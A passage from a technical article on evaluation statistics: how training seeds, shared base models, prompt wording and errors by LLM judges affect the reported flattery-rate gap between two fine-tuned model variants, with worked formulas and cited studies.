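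The developer fine-tuned A and B from the same base model, so the figure for the fine-tuning seed is the closest match. Suppose, for illustration, that flattery also has a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.1 points. Two models trained on the same specification would then typically differ by $\sqrt{2} \times 2.1$, or about 3 points, which is as large as the reported improvement. Combining this with the paired standard error of 1.84 points gives a total standard error of 3.5 points. The 95% interval for the effect of the specification then runs from −3.8 to 9.8 points, and the p-value rises from 0.10 to 0.39. Using 50,000 questions instead of 500 would reduce the total standard error only from 3.5 to 3.0 points.

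One qualification concerns how researchers measure the spread. Retraining can change which questions a model gets wrong without changing its underlying error rate, and on a finite test those changes don't cancel exactly. The spread of scores between runs therefore tends to overstate the true spread. Jordan gives a correction:

$$\hat\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_{\text{runs}}[\hat p] - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}_{\text{runs}}[s_i]\right)$$

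Here $\hat p$ is the rate measured for a run and $s_i$ is its score on question $i$. The subtracted term is the spread that would appear if retraining changed each answer independently. Jordan trained one image classifier 60,000 times. The standard deviation of its test accuracy was 0.15 points before the correction and 0.03 after it. The run with the best score on one half of the test images was no better than average on the other half. More test images would have removed most of the apparent difference between these runs.

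In the refusal results, by contrast, two models with the same base but different fine-tuning seeds failed on almost the same requests, with a correlation of 0.98 after Chang and colleagues removed the answer noise. A shift that is equal on all requests doesn't affect a correlation, so the 2.1 points seem to come mostly from a general change in how readily a model refuses, which would show up on any large set of similar requests.

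### Larger models, with three to five seeds

Those models are tiny by current standards, but seeds also matter in larger ones. The Greek reasoning models whose scores differed by up to 7.7 points came from a base with 36 billion parameters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the pattern as an occasional failure more than an even scatter, because two runs scored almost the same and the third scored far lower. On logic questions, the low run scored 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the others. It also left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, while the others did so on 10% and 3%. The standard deviation of the overall scores was 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7.

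The median lengths of the models' written reasoning were 132, 148 and 152 words. That range is 14% of the average, slightly more than the 10% for accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos nevertheless take the lengths as a sign that such behaviours are stable while accuracy is not. The change in length is easier to detect because it is much larger than the variation between runs. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote a median of about 1,000 words, so a spread of 20 words can't obscure the change. The effects on accuracy were smaller than the spread in accuracy.

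In Han (2026), *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, the effects are about as large as the spread between runs. Han trained a model with 27 billion parameters to give short, conversational answers, then checked for side effects. One test had 8,139 questions about social groups, each with too little information to answer. In three runs with different seeds, the share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points over the original model. The range of 0.68 points is larger than the smallest effect. When Han tested a single model twice, the share moved by only 0.013 points, so retesting alone would have greatly understated the uncertainty. After Han allowed for questions that share a template, only the 1.24-point rise could be distinguished from zero.

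A developer who had only the first run would have reported an effect twice as large as a developer who had only the second. Han's better evidence comes from a control recipe, which used the same prompts and settings but kept the original long answers as training examples. In its three runs, the share of stereotyped answers fell by 1.17, 1.30 and 1.28 points, whereas it rose in every run of the other recipe. This consistency across runs supports a claim about the recipes, which a single pair of models could not have done.

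Seeds also affect how much safety a model loses in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of everyday instructions that contained no safety questions. They ran every combination with five seeds, saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the smaller model fulfilled 73% of them with one seed and 82% with another.

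Answer noise probably contributed to that 9-point range, since their more realistic tests included sampling randomness as well as training randomness. But even if all the variance on each request were answer noise, the scores of five identical models would usually span only 4 or 5 points on a test of this size. The 9-point range is also the widest of many, so a typical pair of runs would be closer together. Fraser and colleagues measured answer noise separately by testing the same model five times, and warn that answer noise alone can give a model a lucky or unlucky score.

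Their main finding held across seeds, with every fine-tuned model substantially more harmful than its original. The effect of sampling temperature was smaller. Models based on the smaller original were more harmful on average at a higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite.

### Giving both variants the same seed

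A developer might try to avoid the problem by training A and B with the same seed. Both variants would then have the same luck, and subtracting one rate from the other would remove it. The researchers behind Collective Constitutional AI used matching seeds for their two models partly for this reason. The idea resembles a paired comparison, and its effect on the variance has the same form:

$$\mathrm{Var}(u_A - u_B) = 2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2(1-\rho)$$

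Here $\rho$ is the correlation between $u_A$ and $u_B$ across seeds. With the illustrative $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ of 2.1 points, the standard deviation of $u_A - u_B$ is 3.0 points if $\rho$ is 0, 2.1 points if $\rho$ is 0.5, and 0.9 points if $\rho$ is 0.9. The argument assumes that $\rho$ is close to 1, but we can't check this with only one model per specification.

Sharing a seed may help less when the training data differ, because the effect of the seed's random numbers depends on the data. If the revised specification leads to a different number of training examples, the same seed shuffles them into a different order. If the number stays the same, the runs still diverge at the first batch that contains a revised example, and every later update starts from different weights. In reinforcement learning, the two models soon write different responses and so learn from different material. In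 some software, the seed also doesn't control all of the randomness. In Han's study, it controlled the order of the examples but not the starting values of the added weights.

Chang and colleagues tested how similarly models behave when they have the same seed and data. They repeated one of the original pretraining runs twice, with the same starting weights and the same text in the same order. They then fine-tuned the resulting models and compared their failure rates on each harmful request. The next table gives the average correlation between two models, corrected for answer noise.

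| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining text and seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining text, with different seeds | 0.814 |

By the end of pretraining, the weights of a run repeated with the same seed were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. The researchers also trained models that shared only the starting weights or only the order of the text, and found no detectable benefit from either. If rounding errors can undo most of the benefit of a shared seed, a change in the data should too.

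This evidence concerns pretraining, which took about 69,000 steps from random weights in these models. Fine-tuning is shorter and begins from a trained model, so two runs have less chance to diverge. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned twelve models a second time with the same base model, seed and data, changing only how the software divided the work among processors. The two versions of each model agreed as closely as answer noise allowed, and their overall failure rates never differed by more than 1 point. Models fine-tuned with different seeds typically had failure rates about 3 points apart. In fine-tuning, a shared seed therefore largely reproduces a model, provided that the data are the same.

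Specifications A and B produce different data, and it is still unclear whether a shared seed helps in that case. In another experiment, the same researchers replaced the safety examples, about 13% of the conversations in the first stage of fine-tuning. The correlation between models with the same base fell to 0.56, far below the 0.81 between models from separate pretraining runs. But the 0.56 is an average over pairs with and without matching seeds, so it doesn't show whether a matching seed preserved any of the correlation. The replacement was also much larger than most revisions of a specification. When a revision affects only a few hundred examples, the two runs might stay close enough for a shared seed to cancel much of the random variation between them.

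A developer can check whether pairing runs by seed helps by training both variants with each of several seeds. If the gap between A and B varies less when their seeds match than when they don't, then $\rho$ is positive and the pairing is useful. Matching seeds takes no extra work, so there is little reason not to do it. If the developer hasn't checked $\rho$, it is safer to treat the two runs as independent when calculating an error bar.

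### What a shared base model cancels

Sharing a base model does much more than sharing a seed. We can write the true flattery rate of a model trained on specification $S$ as

$$\theta_S + b + c_S + s$$

where $\theta_S$ is now the average for the specification across base models as well as seeds. The base model's general tendency to flatter is $b$, and $c_S$ is any extra effect that this specification has on this base. The last term, $s$, is the luck of the fine-tuning run. Subtracting model B's rate from model A's gives

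$$(\theta_A - \theta_B) + (c_A - c_B) + (s_A - s_B)$$

The difference between two models that share a base does not include the term $b$. In the refusal study, sharing a base would remove the 2.7 points due to the base model. Two models fine-tuned from separate pretraining runs would typically differ by about 4.9 points on the harmful requests, compared with 3.0 for two models that share a base. Most developers who revise a specification get this benefit without planning for it, because they retrain from the same starting model.

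More fine-tuning runs average out $s$ but not $c$, so the term $c_A - c_B$ remains, and with one base model it can't be separated from the effect of the specification. Replacing the safety examples gives some idea of the size of $c$. On base models pretrained on one body of text, the new examples reduced the failure rate from about 49% to 25%. On base models pretrained on two other bodies of text, which overlapped heavily with the first, it fell from 52% to 36% and from 52% to 38%. The reduction was therefore 24, 16 or 14 points, depending on the pretraining. All three effects are in the same direction, but an effect of only 3 points on one base model could plausibly vanish or change sign on another.

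How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. If it will release an assistant built on this base model, it only needs to know that specification B works better on this model. It can't assume that the advantage will carry over to next year's base model. To claim that specification B reduces flattery in general, it would need results from several base models, and few organisations can pretrain a large model more than once to get them.

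### Why some behaviours vary more than others

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that a new seed makes a model slightly more inclined to flatter on every question, by adding a small amount $\delta$ to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$. The rate on each question then changes by approximately

$$r(1-r)\,\delta$$

For example, a $\delta$ of 0.2 moves a rate of 50% by 5 points, a rate of 20% by about 3 points, and a rate of 2% by less than half a point. The factor $r(1-r)$ is also the answer noise on that question, so the questions with the noisiest answers are the most likely to shift between seeds. Real seeds won't shift every question equally, but this factor explains why behaviours that almost always or almost never occur look stable. All three Greek models, for instance, reasoned in Greek on practically every question, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that a measure at its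 ceiling has little room to vary.

Training also controls some behaviours more directly than others. Han's three style models were trained to give shorter answers, and their median lengths were 152, 74 and 118 characters. That twofold range is small compared with the drop from the original model's median of over 1,300 characters. The change in stereotyped answers was a side effect that no training example addressed, and it varied between runs by about as much as the size of the change itself. A revised passage on flattery would presumably act on flattery directly, but its effects on other behaviours, such as refusals, are more likely to be hidden by run-to-run variation.

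The training examples can make a recipe unstable. Han trained four versions of the Korean model that differed only in the form of the example answers, with three seeds each, and measured how often each model gave an answer when it should have said that it couldn't know. For three of the versions, the spread across seeds was 0.2 to 0.9 points. The fourth version used short answers that kept their hedges and clarifying questions, and its results were −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points relative to the original model. Han doesn't identify the cause. Brief but noncommittal examples may leave the model more than one way to imitate them, and different runs may learn different ways. A developer can't assume that the spread measured for one specification applies to another.

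Some runs fail, which increases the spread of scores on certain tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points for recognising duplicate questions and 18 points for one test of whether a sentence follows from another. The 18-point figure suggests that some runs never learned the task. Larger training sets were weakly associated with smaller spreads (correlation −0.25). Individual answers can also differ between runs when accuracy is steady. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two runs typically disagreed on about 5% of the answers.

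Longer training reduced the variation in Jordan's image classifiers, where the corrected standard deviation fell from 0.52 points after 4 passes through the data to 0.03 after 64. Language models usually get only a few passes in fine-tuning, so their variation may not fall that low. Using a larger model does not clearly reduce the variation either. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned twelve models at each of three sizes, all pretrained on the same body of text. Failure rates varied by 6 points at 150 million parameters, 14 at 300 million and 6 at 1 billion.

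None of these studies measured flattery, so the 2.1 points used for the illustrative pair could be far too high or too low. The flattery rates of 17% to 20% are also too far from 0% for arithmetic alone to keep them steady. The developer can find out how much flattery actually varies between runs only by training recipe A or recipe B again.

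## Differences that depend on how the test is worded

A language model's answers can change when a tester rewords a prompt (the text the model receives) or alters its layout, even if the prompt still asks for the same thing. This tendency is called prompt sensitivity. For example, a user who wants an opinion on a business plan can write "What do you think of this plan?" or "Please read the plan below and give me your opinion," and a model may flatter more often in reply to one than the other. Models A and B have so far answered only one wording of each question, so the 3-point gap between them might not appear with another wording.

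### Shared and unequal shifts

Suppose the developer writes eight wordings of the request and tests both models with each wording on the same 500 questions. Wording 1 is the original.

| Wording | A flatters | B flatters | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% | 3 |
| 2 | 26% | 22% | 4 |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| 4 | 31% | 24% | 7 |
| 5 | 18% | 20% | −2 |
| 6 | 23% | 18% | 5 |
| 7 | 16% | 15% | 1 |
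| 8 | 28% | 22% | 6 |
| Average | 22% | 19% | 3 |

Write $p_m$ for model $m$'s flattery rate averaged over all equivalent wordings. Under wording $w$ its rate is

$$p_m + h_w + k_{m,w}$$

Here $h_w$ is the shift that the wording causes in both models, and $k_{m,w}$ is any further shift in model $m$ alone. The gap under that wording is then

$$(p_A - p_B) + (k_{A,w} - k_{B,w})$$

A change in wording affects the gap between the models only if it shifts their rates by different amounts. If wording 4 had raised both rates by 11 points, the gap would still be 3 points. Wording 5 shifts the two rates unequally, by enough to reverse the gap.

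We can't tell from model A's scores alone which kind of shift occurred, because they contain only the sum of $h_w$ and $k_{A,w}$. A's rate rises from 20% to 31% under wording 4, and B's might have risen just as much or not at all. The gap between the models can also change with the wording when their rates are highly correlated. The rates in the table have a correlation of 0.91, but the gap ranges from −2 to 7 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of leaderboards for AI agents, likewise ties the reliability of a relative comparison to the parts of the error that differ between models.

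The gap normally changes somewhat even when a wording shifts the log-odds of both models' rates equally. A shift of 0.5 would move A from 20% to about 29% and B from 17% to about 25%, widening the gap from 3 to 4 points. An equal shift could not put B above A, though.

Training on a revised specification could change a model's behaviour more under some wordings than others. If most of the training conversations for the new passage on flattery open with "What do you think of", model B may learn to be frank mainly when a user writes that. The gap between the models would then be real under that wording but small under others.

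### Wordings as a sample

The developer presumably wants to make a claim about people who ask for opinions in their own words. The eight wordings are then a sample from a much larger set, just as the 500 questions are. The eight gaps have a standard deviation of 3.12 points. With so few values, the 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.36 instead of 1.96:

$$3 \pm 2.36 \times \frac{3.12}{\sqrt{8}}$$

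This gives an interval of 0.4 to 5.6 points. It includes answer noise, because each gap comes from a fresh set of answers, but not question noise, because all eight gaps come from the same questions. Adding the question noise assumed earlier for this pair (0.029 of the 0.169 variance) widens the interval to about 0.1 to 5.9 points.

The paired interval from wording 1 alone was −0.6 to 6.6. It is wider than the interval based on 4,000 answers per model because it uses only 500, and it applies only to wording 1. The same method would have given roughly 3.4 to 10.6 with wording 4 and −5.6 to 1.6 with wording 5. These two intervals don't overlap, even though the models and questions are the same.

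Part of the spread among the eight gaps is answer noise, which alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Removing it leaves $\sqrt{3.12^2 - 1.67^2}$, or about 2.6 points, as the effect of the wordings. If the developer had tested only wording 1 but wanted to generalise to others, the standard error would be $\sqrt{1.84^2 + 2.63^2}$, or 3.2 points, and the interval would run from −3.3 to 9.3. More questions would not reduce the 2.6 points, because a wording that applies to the whole test affects the results on all 500 questions together, so its effect doesn't average out over questions as ordinary answer noise does. Wang, by contrast, counts prompt formatting as one more source of answer noise.

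Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how often nominal 95% intervals from one configuration of judge and instructions contained the average over all configurations. The intervals did not account for variation between configurations, so as the data grew, they shrank around the result for that one configuration and contained the overall average less often. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time.

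The developer could use several wordings without collecting more answers by dividing the 500 questions among the eight wordings and giving both models the same wording of each question. With the figures above, the standard error would fall from 3.2 points to about 2.1. Using more wordings does not reduce run-to-run variation. With the illustrative 3.0 points from the previous section, even the full eight-wording test would leave a standard error of about 3.3 points on the effect of the specification.

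### How unequal the shifts are between real models

Changing a prompt's formatting can change a model's accuracy even when the prompt's meaning stays the same. The best-known early evidence is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which used a set of rules to vary the capital letters, spacing and separators in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Across ten random formats per task, the median difference in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy changed by 76 points.

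More important for comparing models, a format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of two models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family led by at least 2 points under one format, switching formats put the other ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant by McNemar's test on 1,000 questions.

Those models are now very old. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with later models, including two commercial ones from 2025. It altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. The next table shows how many points of accuracy four of the eight models lost to the most damaging alteration of each kind, averaged over the tests. Padding means adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

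| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered all four models' scores by similar amounts, so much of that drop is shared. Padding lowered one model's score by less than a point and another's by more than 21, a difference large enough to reverse most comparisons. Paraphrasing, the alteration most similar to the eight wordings of the flattery test, lowered scores by about a point or less for all of the eight models except GPT-5.

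Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changed the ranking of the six openly available models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates how often any particular pair swapped places, because it includes swaps between any two of the six, even two that were almost tied. They ran each condition once, so random variation in the answers could explain some of the swaps.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, separated the shared shift from the unequal one directly. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers per model to each, and an automated system scored the ideas for originality. The variance of the scores divided as follows:

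| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% |
| Prompt, same for all models (shared shift) | 36.4% |
| Prompt, specific to a model (unequal shift) | 12.1% |
| Repeated answers | 10.6% |

Three quarters of the variance due to prompts therefore did not affect comparisons between the models. Because of the rest, a comparison under one prompt would typically be off by about half of the typical difference between two of these models ($\sqrt{12.1/40.9} = 0.54$). Both prompt figures are probably too high for rewording alone, since five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona, and only four were small changes to the basic request.

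Unequal shifts also occur when models work as agents. A harness is the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The part of a score specific to the combination of model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points for the gap between two models. The published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Messing's intervals, which also allow for the choice of tasks and harness, separated none.

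None of these experiments compared two models fine-tuned on different value specifications. Variants that share a base model and most of their training data should respond to wording more similarly than models from different companies do. But the difference between such variants is also much smaller, so a change in wording could hide it by shifting one variant's answers slightly more than the other's.

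### Questionnaires about values

A tester may measure a model's values by asking it questions from surveys of people, which it answers by picking from a list such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 such questions to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, asked for a number instead of the option's text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

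In one study, models rated pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Requiring an explanation before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. Varying the rating scale between four, five and six points changed them significantly on five.

Khan and colleagues' clearest case concerns forced choice. Other researchers had asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues gave it a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, its answers produced a ranking of countries. Two variants that both chose "no preference" would look identical on the five-point scale but might differ once that option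 was removed. That difference would show only how they behave when they can't decline to choose, and whether it matters depends on whether users ever put the model in that position.

Changes to a prompt seem to affect answers about values more than answers about facts. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) applied the same seven kinds of change to three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions, using models from four families at temperature zero. They measured consistency as the share of versions of a question that receive its most common answer, which averaged 0.85 for factual questions and 0.79 for opinion questions. Paraphrasing had a mild effect (0.94 and 0.89), while reordering the answer options was by far the most disruptive (0.49 and 0.33). The 0.33 may be unreliable, because the procedure tracks the correct answer through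 each reordering and opinion questions have no correct answer. The models also differed significantly in which changes affected them, which is evidence that the same change can shift models by different amounts.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten survey questions under 30 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). The prompts differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they added the spread across prompts to the spread across repeated answers. This combined noise was larger than the spread between models in 49 of 117 cases.

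This comparison is stricter than necessary for a developer who tests both variants with the same prompts, because it counts shared shifts as noise. Nguyen and Ahmad's other results show both shared shifts and shifts that differed between models. They plotted the models on a map that researchers use to place countries by their values. Friendly and combative prompts moved the models in a common direction on average. But a change of tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units, about the distance between some countries, and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11, so a comparison of those two would depend heavily on the tone.

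Other studies found more stability. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), reordering the options affected the political answers of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but models with 70 billion or more were robust to it. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared four phrasings of an instruction to answer consistently and found only small differences among them, but telling the model to be inconsistent had a large effect.

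### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have blamed models for a fault in the scoring. In many tests, a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, or searches the reply for a pattern such as "Answer: B". If a new wording leads the model to write "the second option" instead, the program marks a correct answer wrong, and accuracy appears to fall.

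To test this, they ran seven models on six sets of questions with 12 wordings each, and scored most of the answers twice, once by the usual rules and once with a judge that was given the correct answer. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2 9B's accuracy across wordings was 28 points under the rules and 0.5 points with the judge. For the four openly available models, the average rank correlation between wordings rose from 0.30 under the rules to 0.92 with the judge. Human raters largely agreed with the judge. The two methods gave similar results on a mathematics test whose rules recognised equivalent expressions, so careful rules can work as well as a judge.

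In Messing's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and the wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall result. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote longer replies, many of which hit the length limit. Counting those unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%.

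This argument is strong for the tests it covers, all of which have a reference answer. It probably explains some of the largest early figures, including part of Sclar and colleagues' results, which mostly came from comparing option probabilities. It explains much less about the value questionnaires. GPT-4o chooses "no preference" every time it can, and that result doesn't come from a program misreading its replies. Hua and colleagues also measured the stability of overall accuracy, which can hide changes on individual questions. Even when human raters judged the answers, 27% of questions were answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others.

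The flattery test only partly resembles the tests in either body of evidence. A judge scores its free-text replies, so rigid matching isn't a problem, but the judge has no reference answer to compare them with. The questionnaire studies mostly used fixed options, and their most disruptive change, reordering the options, isn't possible in a request for an opinion on a business plan. The developer would have to measure how much paraphrasing shifts the flattery rates of two similar variants.

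### Choosing wordings before seeing results

The interval of 0.4 to 5.6 points is valid only if the developer chose the eight wordings without knowing their gaps. Khan and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the social sciences in which researchers publish their plan before running the experiment. Nguyen and Ahmad advise fixing the system prompt in advance and reporting results for at least one alternative.

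The plan needs a rule for what counts as the same question. Messing requires that all versions keep the same task, content, answer format and amount of reasoning. Under that rule, "Be brutally honest about this plan" is not a rewording of "What do you think of this plan?", because it changes the task. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) deliberately made changes of this kind. They started with fairly neutral requests that bring two values into conflict, then added versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values. Such versions make a test harder and may well be worth including, but as separate questions with their own results.

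With the rule in place, the developer can collect a large pool of wordings, perhaps from real users' messages, and draw eight at random. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can paraphrase survey questions and reorder their options automatically. However, Romanou and colleagues suspect that paraphrases written by a language model standardise the language and so make questions easier for models. If the paraphrases are also too similar, the interval will be too narrow. People who haven't seen any results should check the pool for wordings that change the request. The developer then tests both variants on the same eight wordings and reports the gap for each. If the model will only ever receive one wording, such as a product's fixed instructions, the developer can test that wording instead of drawing at random.

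Choosing the wording with the largest gap biases the estimate upwards. If the gaps vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ and follow a normal distribution, the largest of $K$ exceeds their true average by an expected

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_K)]\,\sigma$$

where the $Z$s are independent standard normal values. Messing uses this formula for developers who submit many versions of a model to a leaderboard and publish only the best score. For eight wordings the first factor is 1.42. With a $\sigma$ of 3.1 points, a developer with two equally flattering models would on average report an improvement of 4.4 points. This doesn't take any intent to deceive. A tester who keeps adjusting the questions until the test "picks up" the expected improvement is making the same selection.

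Repeating the test with the chosen wording would not reveal the problem. Wording 4 has a gap of 7 points, 4 above the average of 3. By the earlier estimate, about 70% of the variance among the gaps comes from the wordings and the rest from answer noise, so the expected gap if the developer ran wording 4 again would be nearly 6 points. That would look like a successful replication. To get an estimate close to 3, the developer would need wordings that played no part in the selection.

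## Errors made by the model that scores the answers

The flattery rates of models A and B are calculated from a judge's verdicts, and the calculations so far assume those verdicts are correct. But judges make mistakes, and if a judge makes more of them on one variant than on the other, it can create a gap between the rates that more questions or more training runs won't remove.

### From a reply to a score

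For each test question, a program sends the judge an instruction, the question and the model's reply. The instruction defines the behaviour, for example "Mark the reply as flattering if it praises the plan more than the plan deserves", and lists the allowed labels. The judge writes a label, sometimes after reasoning, and the program converts the label to a 1 or a 0. In the refusal study by Chang and colleagues, the main judge was WildGuard, a model built for this kind of labelling. It labels whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was a refusal and whether the reply was harmful. The researchers counted only the refusal label.

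The developer also needs a rule for replies that get no label. In *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet, as a judge, declined about 25% of the time when asked which of two passages was more relevant to a query. Leaving out unlabelled replies can distort a comparison if they are more common for one variant.

A judge's false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of frank replies that it marks as flattering. Its false-negative rate, $g$, is the share of flattering replies that it misses. If a model's true flattery rate is $t$, the judge will on average mark this share of its replies as flattering:

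$$p = t(1-g) + (1-t)f = f + (1-f-g)\,t$$

### Equal and unequal error rates

Suppose the judge has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 20% on both variants. The factor $1-f-g$ is then 0.75. If model A truly flatters on 20% of questions and model B on 16%, the judge reports 20% and 17%. The false positives add the same 5 points to both rates, so they don't affect the gap, but the factor of 0.75 shrinks it from 4 points to 3. Equal error rates can hide a difference but can't create one, and they can reverse one only if the judge is worse than chance.

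Now suppose that specification B also tells the model to skip pleasantries. Model A opens even its harshest reviews with "What an exciting idea!", and the judge sometimes mistakes this for flattery. Model B gets straight to the point. Both models overpraise exactly 100 of the 500 plans:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies | 100 | 100 |
| Flattering replies that the judge marks as flattering | 80 | 80 |
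| Frank replies | 400 | 400 |
| Frank replies that the judge marks as flattering | 20 | 5 |
| Total marked as flattering | 100 | 85 |

The developer reported these totals. If the scoring model has a false-positive rate of 5% on A's replies and 1.25% on B's, that is enough to produce the whole improvement. False positives matter more than false negatives here because most replies are frank. Each extra percentage point in the false-positive rate for one model moves the gap by 0.8 points, while an extra point in the false-negative rate moves it by 0.2.

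Retraining wouldn't expose this error. Every model trained on specification B would skip the pleasantries, so the false gap would appear with every seed. The developer could then conclude that the specification reduced flattery when it had only changed the tone.

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that adding text that changed only the tone of replies altered up to 2.1% of correct verdicts from the more susceptible safety judges, but had little effect on most judges. A 2-point difference in false-positive rates would account for 1.6 points in the flattery test, about half of the reported gap. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes that safety judges also become less reliable when the responses come from different models.

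Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics questions with known answers. Their accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but when Mistral Large judged the answers, the difference was 4.6 points in the opposite direction. These models come from different companies. Two variants of one model probably write more alike, but the difference between them is also likely to be small.

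### Correcting the rate

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the earlier equation for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists already used for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat t = \frac{\hat p - \hat f}{1 - \hat f - \hat g}$$

Suppose people label 250 further replies from model A and find that 200 are frank and 50 flattering. The judge marked 10 of the frank ones as flattering (5%) and missed 10 of the flattering ones (20%). Model A's corrected rate is $(0.20 - 0.05)/0.75$, or 20%, the same as its uncorrected rate, because the judge's false positives and misses happen to balance. If the same error rates apply to model B, its corrected rate is $(0.17 - 0.05)/0.75$, or 16%.

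The error rates are themselves estimates from limited samples, which adds to the uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat t)^2 \approx \frac{\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat t)^2\,\mathrm{SE}(\hat f)^2 + \hat t^2\,\mathrm{SE}(\hat g)^2}{(1-\hat f-\hat g)^2}$$

For model A, the standard error was 1.8 points before the correction. Dividing by 0.75 raises it to 2.4, and the uncertainty in the error rates raises it to 3.3. The 95% interval for A's flattery rate widens from 16.5%–23.5% to 13.6%–26.4%.

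The effect on the gap depends on whether the developer assumes that the judge errs equally on both models. The next table is also illustrative. Its last row assumes that people label 250 replies from each model and happen to find that the judge has the same error rates on both.

| | Gap (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3 | 1.8 | −0.6 to 6.6 |
| Corrected, one set of error rates for both | 4 | 2.5 | −0.8 to 8.8 |
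| Corrected, error rates measured separately | 4 | 3.9 | −3.7 to 11.7 |

Correcting both variants with one set of error rates enlarges the gap and its standard error almost equally, so the evidence for a difference is no stronger than before. The problem with the pleasantries can also still mislead the developer. If B's false-positive rate is really 1.25%, the shared correction enlarges a false gap from 3 points to 4. Correcting B with its own error rate gives $(0.17 - 0.0125)/0.7875$, which is 20%, and the gap disappears.

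Fiedler simulated this mistake, correcting both models with shared error rates, using a poor judge for which $1-f-g$ was 0.3 on the first model and up to 0.6 on the second. When it was 0.6 on the second, the shared correction gave a more biased comparison than not correcting the verdicts at all. On a set of real biology questions, where the judges scored one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, the shared correction produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign.

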